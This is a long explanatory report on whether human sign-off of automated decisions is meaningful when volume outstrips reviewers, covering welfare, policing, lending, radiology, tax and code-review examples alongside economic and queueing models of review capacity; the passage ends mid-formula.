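# Automated decisions and human review when there is more data than people can interpret

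## What happens when decisions outnumber the people who can judge them

Many organisations use software to sort, score or propose outcomes for more cases than their staff could study individually, and many still have a person approve the results. Some welfare offices, police forces, social media companies and armies work this way. Whether the approval makes any difference depends on how many cases arrive, how soon each needs a decision, and whether anyone on staff can tell a good decision from a bad one.

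Suppose an official in a benefits office starts the day with 500 automated proposals, each to pay, refuse or investigate one claimant. The official can approve or reject each proposal. Reading a claimant's file takes twenty minutes, but finishing all 500 cases in a seven-hour day leaves about 50 seconds for each. If the official clears the queue by evening, the office can truthfully report that a person made every decision, even though that person didn't have time to read most of the files.

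Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used a program to sort job seekers into three categories based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help each person got. Advisers had the authority to change it, but the European Data Protection Supervisor reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the program. In some offices, it adds, managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared questions from their superiors.

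In this report, a *recommendation* is an outcome that a machine proposes for one case and a person may accept or reject. The *reviewer* is the person who must approve, reject or check it. An *automated decision* is one whose outcome a machine fixes, whether or not a person formally approves it. This definition is broader than common usage, which treats a decision as human if a person signs it. The EDPS is more cautious and does not class every system that makes recommendations as automated decision-making. But it holds that the process is in effect automated once a reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and it advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume that their process is automated. Some researchers call this "quasi-automation". One of them told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that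 the term describes a process in which somebody looks at the case for three to five seconds.

*Nominal review* is formal approval with no real chance of changing the outcome. Review can be more than nominal even if the reviewer rarely changes anything, so a high rate of agreement doesn't settle the question. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of Viogén, a program that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to an audit that the EDPS cites. They could have done so without thinking about the score, or after thinking hard and mostly agreeing with it. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a framework for research teams, gives a more useful test. It treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and really override the recommendation or pass it upward. The official with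 50 seconds can't inspect the evidence and the objections, and probably can't ask for further checks.

### Too much, too fast, too complex

Defenders and critics of such arrangements often say that reviewers "can't keep up". The phrase covers three different shortages, and fixing one may not help with another.

The plainest problem is that there is more material than the available people can read. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* collects the explanations that online platforms must give users when they remove or restrict content. In the 180 days to early September 2026 it received about 3.8 billion of them, or about 21 million a day, and platforms had marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated. A person had some part, at least on paper, in the remaining 12 million or so a day. These decisions need not be hard individually, but there are too many of them, and adding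 staff would help in proportion to the number added. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), an economics paper, treats the share that people can check as their capacity divided by the load, so the share falls when volume grows and staffing doesn't. The paper cautions that this ratio does not give the error rate among unchecked decisions.

A shortage of time differs from a shortage of reviewers because it can arise even when a reviewer has only one case. The US Army's C-RAM system shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who wrote that the system's operator can only veto its decisions, has about half a second to do so, and is little inclined to challenge them. Hiring more operators would not give any of them more time. The organisation can only have people make the judgement earlier, when they decide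 what the system may fire at and where, or accept a slower response.

The official's 50 seconds are an example of the first shortage, though they look like the second. A claimant's case doesn't expire after a minute, and the office set both the length of the queue and the number of staff, so it could change either. The same is true for the content moderators who, as the EDPS notes, have seconds to judge a flagged item.

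There are also patterns that no person could interpret, even with unlimited time. A model may combine thousands of weak signals into a score in a way that nobody, including its builders, can follow. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which the EDPS quotes at length. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. Bainbridge wrote that the monitor "has been given an impossible task", because the operator cannot check in real time that the computer follows its rules and can at best judge whether its decisions look acceptable.

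People can sometimes check an answer without following how the machine reached it. Anyone can see that a generated picture of a hand has six fingers without knowing how the network drew it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely adopted AI products were mostly ones whose output people could verify in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. Review becomes impossible when people can check neither the answer nor the working, as with a credit score. A lender who refuses an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid, and the EDPS points out that reviewers of such scores often have no baseline of their own to compare with. More time does not give them one. Explanations from the machine may not help either. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* reports that explanations and confidence scores have not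 reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines. The remaining remedies are to use a simpler model whose rules a person can read, or to test the results over many cases instead of inspecting each one.

### Where the person stands in the process

Organisations usually put people in one of three positions. In the first, a reviewer must approve each case before anything happens. In the second, the machine acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can stop it. In the third, people set the rules, let the machine run, and check the results afterwards.

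Policy documents have their own names for these positions, but don't use the names consistently. "Human in the loop" corresponds roughly to approving each case. Human Rights Watch applied the term to robotic weapons that can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it in a footnote as human intervention in every decision cycle, and adds that this is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". For Human Rights Watch, "human on the loop" means that an operator oversees the machine and can override it. For the Commission, it means that people can intervene while the system is being designed and monitor it once it runs. One organisation could therefore promise a human on the loop and mean an operator ready to override the machine, while another could mean an engineer who reads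 weekly statistics. The third position is closest to the Commission's "human in command", the power to oversee the system's whole activity and decide when, how or whether to use it.

The vagueness matters because governments write these phrases into policy. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) cites a US rule that forbids executive agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. DiNapoli writes that the phrase generally conveys "a degree of direct human involvement", but the phrase does not specify how much.

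Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, propose a stricter test taken from the mathematics of computation. They ask whether the person's answer can change which outcomes the machine may still reach, other than by halting it. Their example is a car's route planner. If it shows one route for the driver to accept or refuse, they call the driver's role "trivial monitoring". If it shows several and the driver picks one, the driver takes the last step of the decision. If the driver and planner work out the destination, timing and stops together, the driver shapes the result from the start.

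By this test, the official with the 500 cases may have less control than the organisation chart suggests. If "reject" only sends the file back into the system, the official can stop a decision but cannot replace it. How bad that is depends on what the system does. The power to stop a missile launch is most of the power one would want a person to have, but an official who can stop a wrongful refusal of benefits and cannot order payment leaves the claimant with nothing. Chiodo and colleagues also argue that people who can only proceed or halt are especially prone to fatigue, lack of nerve and automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. They infer this from the passivity of the role, not from an experiment, but the C-RAM case makes it hard to dispute.

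Workplace rules can change how much say people have over automated decisions, even when the software stays the same. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a hypothetical program that recommends how to divide up work. In one workplace, staff can question the recommendations and a manager decides whether to adopt them. In another, the recommendations are default assignments, and employees must justify any departure from them. Human oversight can also become too limited for a system to be accurately described as supervised. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if that person's oversight was so limited that they were effectively out of the loop.

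### How a machine decides while a person signs

In a 1971 essay, Herbert Simon, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1978, traced the problem to limited attention. Information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, he argued, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the recipient, and Simon advised friends to include their reading time when working out what their newspaper cost them. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) reprints the main passages of the essay.

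Simon drew from this the design rule that a new computer or department lightens the load on everyone else only if it absorbs more information than it puts out. The benefits program takes in a thick file and puts out one line, but it saves attention only to the extent that the reviewer leaves the file shut. If the reviewer has to open the file to judge the line, the program has saved no attention and has added a line to read. An office therefore can't get the full saving in staff time and also give each case a real review, because the review takes up the time the program was meant to save.

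Catalini and colleagues update the argument with two cost curves. The cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result stays high because it requires human time and experience. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens, and the authors conclude that firms will find it privately rational to deploy unverified work. This conclusion comes from a theoretical model and depends on the assumption that verification stays mostly human. The gap is narrower where software can do part of the checking, although they warn that a machine checker may miss the same errors as the machine it checks.

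Scarce attention explains why reviewers skim. It takes a further step to explain why power moves to whoever, or whatever, wrote the recommendation. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, supplied that step before anyone applied it to AI. *Formal authority*, in their terms, is the right to decide. *Real authority* is effective control over decisions. Their model has a boss with the formal right and a subordinate who proposes projects. The boss can spend effort to learn what the projects are worth, and succeeds with probability $E$. The subordinate learns it with probability $e$. An informed boss picks the best project, worth $B$. An uninformed boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice would probably be worse, and gets on average a fraction $\alpha$ of $B$. The boss's expected payoff is

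$$EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g(E),$$

where $g(E)$ is the cost of the effort. The subordinate has real authority whenever the boss is uninformed and the subordinate is not.

If a program replaces the subordinate, always has a recommendation ($e = 1$), and its recommendations yield on average 95% of what the best choices would ($\alpha = 0.95$), a reviewer who opens no files gets $0.95B$. Studying every file perfectly would add $0.05B$, minus the value of the time and effort spent. Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible response to having little time and a machine that is usually right, not a sign of laziness or stupidity. The better the machine, the less there is to gain by looking. But an average loss of 5% could mean slightly poor decisions for everybody or a ruinous one for one claimant in twenty, and the formula counts only the benefit to the organisation, not to the claimant.

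Aghion and Tirole also find that a boss with many subordinates has less attention for each and "involuntarily endorses many suboptimal projects". The more urgent a decision is, the less the boss investigates it, and if the boss trusts the subordinate enough, an urgent decision gets no investigation at all. In what they call contingent delegation, the subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss can halt the project later at some cost, like a supervisor with a stop button. Because stopping is expensive, the boss intervenes only to prevent large losses and knowingly lets smaller mistakes stand.

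Aghion and Tirole found that some overload is good for a firm, because subordinates who expect to get their way put more effort into finding good projects. This advantage disappears when a machine takes the subordinate's role. An automated benefits program, for example, works the same way however busy its reviewers are, so the organisation loses control without gaining the extra initiative that might have compensated for it.

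Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, extends the distinction to AI systems that advise managers. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even though managers keep the formal sign-off, because they choose only among what they are shown. Park adds that the vendor has already shaped which recommendations the system will produce, in ways the buyer can neither inspect nor renegotiate. Some of the real authority may therefore lie outside the organisation.

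The person with formal authority over a decision still tends to be blamed when it goes wrong. Chiodo and colleagues borrow the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a reviewer who is held accountable when a faulty system fails, which allows the system to stay in use. Aghion and Tirole noted a view then gaining ground among lawyers that liability should take account of real authority, so that a superior who oversees few activities should be more liable for failures in them than one who oversees many. By that reasoning, the official with 500 cases a day would bear little of the liability, and the manager who set that caseload would bear much more.

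## Deciding what to delegate and what the speed is worth

A manager who gives one official 500 cases a day usually has reasons for relying on software. It costs little per case, applicants get an answer sooner, and two people with the same facts are more likely to get the same outcome. The software may also make fewer mistakes than the staff, and a firm that delays adopting it may lose customers to rivals that already use it.

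### Faster decisions

Faster processing is easy to measure but hard to attribute to software alone. The US Social Security Administration (2026) has put over 340,000 Medicare claims through "straight-through processing", in which software handles a claim from application to outcome without staff involvement, and is extending the method to some retirement claims. Officials at the US Department of Veterans Affairs credit automation for faster processing of disability claims. The average time has fallen from 141.5 to 80.7 days since January 2025, the trade outlet MeriTalk reports, while measured accuracy rose to 94.02%, the highest in two years.

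That before-and-after comparison included no similar claims handled the old way at the same time, so other changes could explain part of the difference. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that a department official told Congress the department had also moved resources to priority areas. The department's software gathers evidence and does not make the final decision. In 2023, an inspector general found that the software had missed relevant information and identified false evidence, which led to inaccurate decisions, according to The War Horse, a news site that covers the military.

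*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) timed the work more directly at a Singapore hospital. Eight radiologists reported on 1,054 chest X-rays in the usual order and without help. After a four-week break, they reported on the same films with software that put urgent ones first, marked suspected findings and helped draft the report. The median time per film fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds, and to 12 seconds for normal films. The hospital reports on about 145,000 chest X-rays a year, so saving a minute and a half on each would free very roughly 3,500 hours of radiologists' time.

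The study did not measure whether the faster reports were right. Radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of films, so they were not just approving drafts, but in only 3% of films did they add a finding the software had missed. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have looked less hard for anything it had not marked. The timings are consistent with both explanations. The 90.6% cut in turnaround is measured from the start of a reporting session, and Sridharan and colleagues warn against treating it as a cut in the time a patient waits.

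Breast cancer screening has better evidence, because a large trial measured accuracy as well. Swedish radiologists normally read every mammogram twice. In the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women, software marked suspicious areas and sent some images to one radiologist and others to two. This cut the reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* that screening found 80.5% of cancers with the software and 73.8% without it. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. The trial's main measure was the rate of cancers that surfaced between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it. This result shows that the new method was no worse on this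 measure, but not that it was better.

A radiologist still read every image in the MASAI trial. Dropping all the second readings would have saved about 50% of the work, so a saving of 44% means that most of them were dropped. The trial therefore doesn't support removing the reader in an organisation that has only one.

### Better decisions, in some jobs

The best-known economic case for machine prediction concerns bail in the United States, where a judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends heavily on predicting what the defendant would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and colleagues, 2018) reports a simulation in which an algorithm's forecasts could cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no more crime.

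Such a comparison is difficult because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues relied on cases reaching judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. One can take the people a lenient judge released, detain those with the highest predicted risk until the jailing rate matches a strict judge's, and compare the remaining crime with that under the strict judge. The method is clever, but it simulates a policy rather than trialling it. It also scores judges on outcomes the researchers chose, so a judge who cares about something else, such as a defendant's job, will look like a poor forecaster of crime. The researchers themselves stress that the value of a prediction depends on specifying what the decision is for.

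A recent experiment in Senegal had a better benchmark, because certified assessors independently estimated the market value of 2,289 properties. Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods of Dakar, with over 41,600 properties, into two groups. In one group, tax officials valued properties by their own judgement. In the other, a formula valued them using satellite images and features that officials had recorded on site. On average, the formula's valuations were 45% closer to market value than the officials' were. A formula that used no input from officials did better still, at 56% closer, because officials had entered some features wrongly.

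Consistency mattered here as much as average accuracy. When officials used their judgement, differences between officials explained 34% of the variation in the gap. They undervalued expensive properties most, so owners of the cheapest fifth paid a higher effective tax rate than owners of the most expensive fifth. These errors seem to have come mostly from a lack of knowledge rather than favouritism, because the officials made the same mistakes when they valued photographs and had nothing to gain. The fully automatic formula brought in 35 units of tax for each unit spent on assessment, compared with 8.5 under the old method. But officials did better with the cheapest fifth of properties, which the formula was more likely to overvalue. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest letting officials value those properties if the government wants to avoid overtaxing them.

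The same tax administration got the opposite result when it automated a different job. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors choose half of Senegal's annual tax audits and a risk-scoring formula choose the other half. The formula's audits uncovered 47% less evasion (an earlier version of the paper put it at 89%) and cost more relative to the evasion they found. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest this was because the inspectors were highly skilled and nobody had a measure of true evasion to tune the formula with, whereas assessors could supply thousands of true property values. If they are right, an organisation should check before delegating whether it can find out the correct answers for at least a sample of cases.

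Lenders can partly do so, since they see which of their loans go bad. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) compared human and machine decisions on 140,000 randomly assigned car-loan applications. The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on complicated ones. This casts doubt on the common plan of automating easy cases and leaving hard ones to staff, at least where "hard" means there are many numbers to combine.

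Adding a person to a lending model doesn't reliably improve it either. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies a Chinese lender that replaced its loan officers with software for over two years, then hired new officers because the software was refusing too many applicants. Officers now meet for about half an hour before deciding. In 52% of approved loans, their decisions earned more than the software's recommendations would have, but their mistakes were bigger than their successes, and on average they reduced profit by about 0.5% of the money lent. They helped more when they used information the software lacked, such as an explanation for a lawsuit, and less when they were tired or behind on targets. The estimate depends on what money not lent would have earned elsewhere, and it leaves out applicants the officers turned down.

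Competition pushes firms to automate before they have this kind of evidence about their own work. *U.S. Banks’ Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending* (2025) reports that the share of US banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019, well before chatbots were widely used, and that heavier users lent more to distant businesses. Those businesses would otherwise be customers of other banks. Heavier users also charged lower rates and had fewer defaults, according to *How AI provides an edge in lending* (Williams, 2025). The US lender Live Oak plans to halve the time from application to funding, to between seven and ten days, according to American Banker's *How AI is quickly overhauling one segment of SBA lending*. Rival banks have to respond to that target even though it is not yet a result.

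### What an error has to cost

Suppose a person costs $20 per case and gets 5% of cases wrong, while a machine costs $0.10 per case and gets 7% wrong. The machine saves $19.90 per case but makes two more errors per hundred cases. It is therefore cheaper overall if each error costs less than $995 ($19.90 ÷ 0.02).

Adding a reviewer who spends $8 worth of time on each machine output costs $800 per hundred cases. The reviewer's *catch rate* is the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer detects and corrects. At a catch rate of one half, review removes 3.5 errors per hundred cases, so it pays once an error costs more than about $229. At a catch rate of zero, review never pays, because the organisation spends $8 a case on sign-off that corrects no errors.

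| Arrangement | Expected cost per case | If an error costs $100 | If an error costs $500 | If an error costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 20 + 0.05 × *L* | $25.00 | $45.00 | $120.00 |
| Machine alone | 0.10 + 0.07 × *L* | $7.10 | $35.10 | $140.10 |
| Machine, review catches half | 8.10 + 0.035 × *L* | $11.60 | $25.60 | $78.10 |
| Machine, review catches none | 8.10 + 0.07 × *L* | $15.10 | $43.10 | $148.10 |

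If reviewers catch half of the machine's errors, the reviewed machine is both cheaper and more accurate than the person, so it is the better choice whatever an error costs. If they catch less than about 11.5%, the reviewed machine is never the cheapest option. The machine alone is cheapest when an error costs less than $995, and the person alone is cheapest when it costs more. These calculations leave out correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. If reviewers wrongly change 1% of correct outputs, the $229 threshold rises to about $311.

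Delay affects which option is best. Suppose each day of waiting costs $2 per case, and the person has a ten-day backlog, the reviewer has a four-day backlog and the machine decides immediately. The machine alone is then better than the person until an error costs $1,995, and review is worthwhile only when an error costs more than about $457. The cost of waiting may also build up unevenly. For example, even a carefully checked loan offer is worth nothing if it arrives after the borrower has signed with another bank.

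The hard part is deciding whose losses to count. A claimant bears most of the harm from waiting for a benefit, and a wrongful refusal may even save the office money. An office that counts only its own spending could therefore calculate that errors and delay cost it almost nothing, and conclude that it should automate every decision without review. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would leave out the harm to the people the office exists to serve.

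A single error rate can also combine two different mistakes, missing a disease and raising a false alarm. On one set of chest X-rays cited in the review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, software found 98% of abnormal films and radiologists found 48%, but the software correctly cleared only 38% of normal films, against the radiologists' 96%. At those rates, if 100 films in 1,000 are abnormal, the software misses 2 and raises 558 false alarms, while the radiologists miss 52 and raise 36. Which is better depends on how the harm from a missed disease compares with the harm from an unnecessary follow-up, so the calculation needs a separate weight for each.

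The 7% is only an average. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) compares an AI system's knowledge to a bridge with alternating spans of 2 and 8 metres. The short spans are safe and the long ones sag. The average span is 5 metres, but a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of supports halves every span but leaves that 80% unchanged. A benchmark that weights every span equally will therefore make the system look safer than it is in use.

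Delegating on the basis of an average error rate can also waste money in the example of the person who costs $20 a case. Suppose the machine gets 1% of routine cases wrong and 25% of unusual ones, and three-quarters of cases are routine, so its average error rate is again 7%. If each error costs $500, delegating everything costs $35.10 a case. Delegating only the routine cases costs about $15 a case, if the person's error rate is 5% on both kinds. But somebody has to tell the two kinds apart in advance, and Gans finds that users may learn to do this slowly when a system's reliability varies in complicated ways.

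### Why checking becomes the expensive part

Catalini and colleagues, whose gap between automation and verification came up earlier, give each side of it a formula. For a task $i$, the cost of automating it and the cost of having a person verify the result are

$$c_A(i)=\frac{\mathcal{H}_i}{K_C\,(A+K_{IP})}, \qquad c_H(i)=w(S)\,\frac{t_{fb}(i)}{S}.$$

In the first formula, $\mathcal{H}_i$ measures how complicated the task is, $K_C$ is computing power, and $A$ and $K_{IP}$ are public and private knowledge. In the second, $S$ is the reviewer's experience, $w(S)$ is the pay for that experience, and $t_{fb}(i)$ is the time until anyone finds out whether the result was right. A firm can automate a task and still verify it if $c_A$ is below the cost of human labour and $c_H$ is no more than the firm will spend on checking.

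The cost of verifying a result depends heavily on how long it takes to appear, which is milliseconds for code that fails to compile but years for an investment in a start-up. Senior staff can shorten the wait by recognising a bad result early, but they cost more, and if their pay rises faster than their speed, verification becomes more expensive as reviewers get better. Tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify fall into what has been called the "runaway risk zone".

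Their claim that value moves to verification follows from the economics of scarcity. When every firm can buy machine output for little more than the cost of computing, no firm can charge much for it. Customers will still pay for assurance that the output is right, so the profit goes to whoever has reliable records of past outcomes, has experts who can certify results, or is willing to pay when a result is wrong.

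In the $20 example, cutting the machine's price from 10 cents to 1 cent saves 9 cents a case, while raising the reviewer's catch rate from 50% to 90% saves $14 if each error costs $500.

Delegation may also leave fewer people able to check the machine's decisions. Catalini and colleagues argue that juniors learn to judge cases by handling routine ones, so a firm that automates the routine cases stops training its future reviewers. Meanwhile, the corrections that senior staff make become training data for the next machine. Catalini and colleagues derive this from assumptions about how people gain experience and do not measure it, but a benefits office could quickly check its own risk by asking how its reviewers in ten years will have gained their early experience with cases.

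### How delegation weakens the checking

The catch rate, treated so far as fixed, depends in practice on whether reviewers think their effort will make any difference. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can let either a person or an AI system decide. The AI's choices may match the employer's wishes more closely. But a person has little reason to study a case if the AI's choice will stand anyway, and the employer may need what the person would have learned. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020), describing the paper, compares this loss of effort to falling asleep at the wheel. An employer who wants people to study cases should be more willing to let them decide, and should spend less on making the AI reliable. Under some conditions, a biased AI is the better choice.

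Suppose the machine in the example improves from 7% errors to 6%, but reviewers relax and catch 30% of its errors instead of half. Then 4.2% of cases end up wrong, up from 3.5%, and each case still costs $8.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, reach a similar result for workers who choose for themselves whether to use AI and how hard to check it. Let $p_w$ and $p_a$ be the chances that the worker and the AI get a task right, $C_w$ and $C_a$ the effort each way costs the worker, and $b$ and $\ell$ what the worker gains from success and loses from failure. A worker prefers unchecked delegation to doing the task by hand when

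$$C_w - C_a > (b+\ell)(p_w-p_a),$$

that is, when the effort saved outweighs the worker's own stake in the lost accuracy. The employer usually has a larger stake. In the paper's main numerical example $b+\ell$ is 14 for the worker and 26 for the employer, the worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%, and using the AI costs no effort. Anyone for whom the task takes more than 1.4 units of effort will prefer to hand it over unchecked. The employer then loses 2.6 units in worse results and recovers at most 1.5, because it counts only 30% of the effort saved.

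If the AI improves to 70%, the worker's threshold drops to 0.7, so someone who needs 1 unit of effort, is poor at spotting AI errors and used to do the job by hand will switch to delegating. The employer loses 1.3 units in results and gains 0.3 in effort. The switch is sudden because, in the basic model, a worker does best by delegating either every task or none, and a small change in the software can change which is better. When Huang and colleagues add a penalty that rises with the share of work delegated, workers switch gradually but still delegate too much.

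One clinician from a radiology dataset illustrates the model. Working alone, this clinician matched the expert labels on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases and took 172.5 seconds per case. With the AI's output, the time fell to 116.8 seconds, but the success rate also fell, to 39.5%. The AI alone matched the labels in 36.8% of cases, and under the model the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors. The drop in the clinician's success rate amounts to two cases out of 38, and the paper presents the example as a way to connect the model to data, not as proof of it.

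One remedy they examine is to reward verification directly where an employer can observe it. In the model, this leads more workers to check. An employer can easily observe how long a file stays open on a reviewer's screen, but paying for that would reward time spent, while the calculation above depends on errors caught.

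## Calculating how much review people can really do

Reviewers can catch errors only in cases they have time to examine. *Review capacity* is the number of cases they can properly examine in a given time. Suppose a benefits agency receives 10,000 recommendations a day and has 20 reviewers, each with six hours for reviews after meetings and breaks. Together they have 120 hours, or about 43 seconds per case. If a proper review takes ten minutes, the agency's capacity is 720 cases a day, or 7.2% of the total.

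Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the condition for real review as

$$V \times L \le C,$$

where $V$ is the number of cases, $L$ is the reviewer time each one needs and $C$ is the reviewer time available. The ratio of capacity to load, $C/(VL)$, is 0.072 here, but it doesn't show how reviewers use their time. They could read 720 files and leave 9,280 shut, or glance at all 10,000. Naito calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutions, and an agency that wants to use it has to measure $L$ for itself.

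$L$ will be too small if it counts only reading time. Naito also counts the time a reviewer needs to work out what kind of statement a document contains and to act on the decision. Acting often takes longest when the reviewer disagrees with the machine and has to write down why. Suppose an approval takes 9 minutes and a rejection takes 29. If reviewers reject 5% of recommendations, the average is 10 minutes. If the machine gets worse and they need to reject 10%, the average rises to 11 minutes and capacity falls from 720 cases to about 655. A reviewer with a queue also has a reason to approve, because one rejection takes about as long as three approvals.

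An agency can estimate $L$ by giving a few reviewers a random set of cases with no queue and no target. Reading speed gives a rough minimum. At 250 words a minute, a 1,500-word file takes six minutes to read, not counting the time the reviewer needs to think about it.

### Below capacity, above it and far above it

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how review changes as decisions arrive faster. The paper is about code that AI agents write, automated tests check, and a developer then approves, but the reasoning applies to other approvals. $G$ is the rate at which decisions needing approval arrive, and $H$ is the rate at which people can properly verify them.

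When $G$ is no higher than $H$, reviewers can study the material themselves and take responsibility for what they sign. When $G$ rises above $H$, they have less time per decision and check less well. When $G$ is far above $H$, they base their approval on substitutes, such as a message that all tests passed. Nobody then has both the authority to make the decision and the capacity to understand it, which is the "vacuum" of the title. For the agency, 700 cases a day would be below capacity. At 1,000 a day, reviewers would have 7.2 minutes for each case, and at 10,000 they have 43 seconds. The approval records would look the same at all three volumes.

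Romanchuk and Bondar present a conceptual model with schematic examples and no data. They claim that review abruptly stops working once arrivals pass some multiple of capacity, but they don't estimate the multiple and say it only has to exist for their argument to hold. This makes the claim hard to refute. If someone found careful review at three times capacity, Romanchuk and Bondar could reply that the threshold was four. The claim also depends on reviewers having to approve every decision individually, under pressure to be fast. The agency's reviewers could still understand 720 cases if it let them concentrate on those.

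An organisation could test the model by randomly varying reviewers' caseloads for a few weeks. It would record how often reviewers opened the source material, whether they could explain their decisions afterwards, and what share of known errors they caught. A sudden drop in the catch rate at some caseload would support the idea of a threshold, while a steady decline would suggest only that reviewers do worse with less time. Romanchuk and Bondar also argue that extra automated checks make reviewers look less closely. The organisation could add such checks to a random half of cases and see whether reviewers opened the source material less often for those cases.

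*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test, using the records of one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed code changes per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the volume of changes had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written reviewer comment fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many changes without comment. This is what one would expect if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for careful review and approved the extra changes without it.

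However, the share of changes that only reversed earlier ones did not rise. Automated review, which had spread from about 19% to 84% of changes, may have caught what people missed, or the earlier human reviews may not have caught much. Reversals are a crude measure, as He and colleagues point out, because they miss problems such as code that is hard to maintain. With twice the load per reviewer, human review became less thorough but did not collapse. The case therefore shows no abrupt threshold, though the load may have been too low to reach one.

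Whether a code change gets reviewed seems to depend more on how many changes the account submits than on whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects and found that people reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate for changes with such traces was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor. People reviewed less than 30% of changes from the accounts that submitted the most, whether or not those accounts used AI. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that a smaller share of agent-written changes than human-written ones received a review, but that the share was improving.

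### Why queues grow before capacity runs out

Reviewers may have enough time on average and still have a long queue. If one reviewer can handle $\mu$ cases an hour and $\lambda$ arrive, the average time from a case's arrival to the end of its review is

$$T=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

For a reviewer who can handle six cases an hour, the formula gives the times in the third column below.

| Load | Arrivals per hour | Average time in the system | If every review takes exactly ten minutes |
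|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 80% | 4.8 | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90% | 5.4 | 100 minutes | 55 minutes |
| 99% | 5.94 | almost 17 hours | about 8½ hours |

The delays happen because cases come in clumps, and a reviewer who is idle before a clump arrives cannot save that time for later. A reviewer at 80% load has 12 spare minutes an hour to catch up, while one at 99% has only 36 seconds.

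The formula applies to one reviewer who works at a steady pace. It assumes that cases arrive independently, at a constant average rate below capacity, and that nobody withdraws a case because of the wait. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which many reviews are short and a few are very long. The 17-hour wait is a long-run average. At 99% load, a queue that starts empty takes thousands of working hours to settle, so the average wait would rise slowly to that level.

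Sharing a queue greatly reduces the average time per case. If 20 such reviewers at 99% load each have a separate queue, the average is 17 hours. If they take cases from one common queue, it is just under an hour, because each case goes to whoever is free next.

Variation in review times makes the wait longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula for the wait before a review begins,

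$$W=\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\times\frac{1+c^2}{2}\times m,$$

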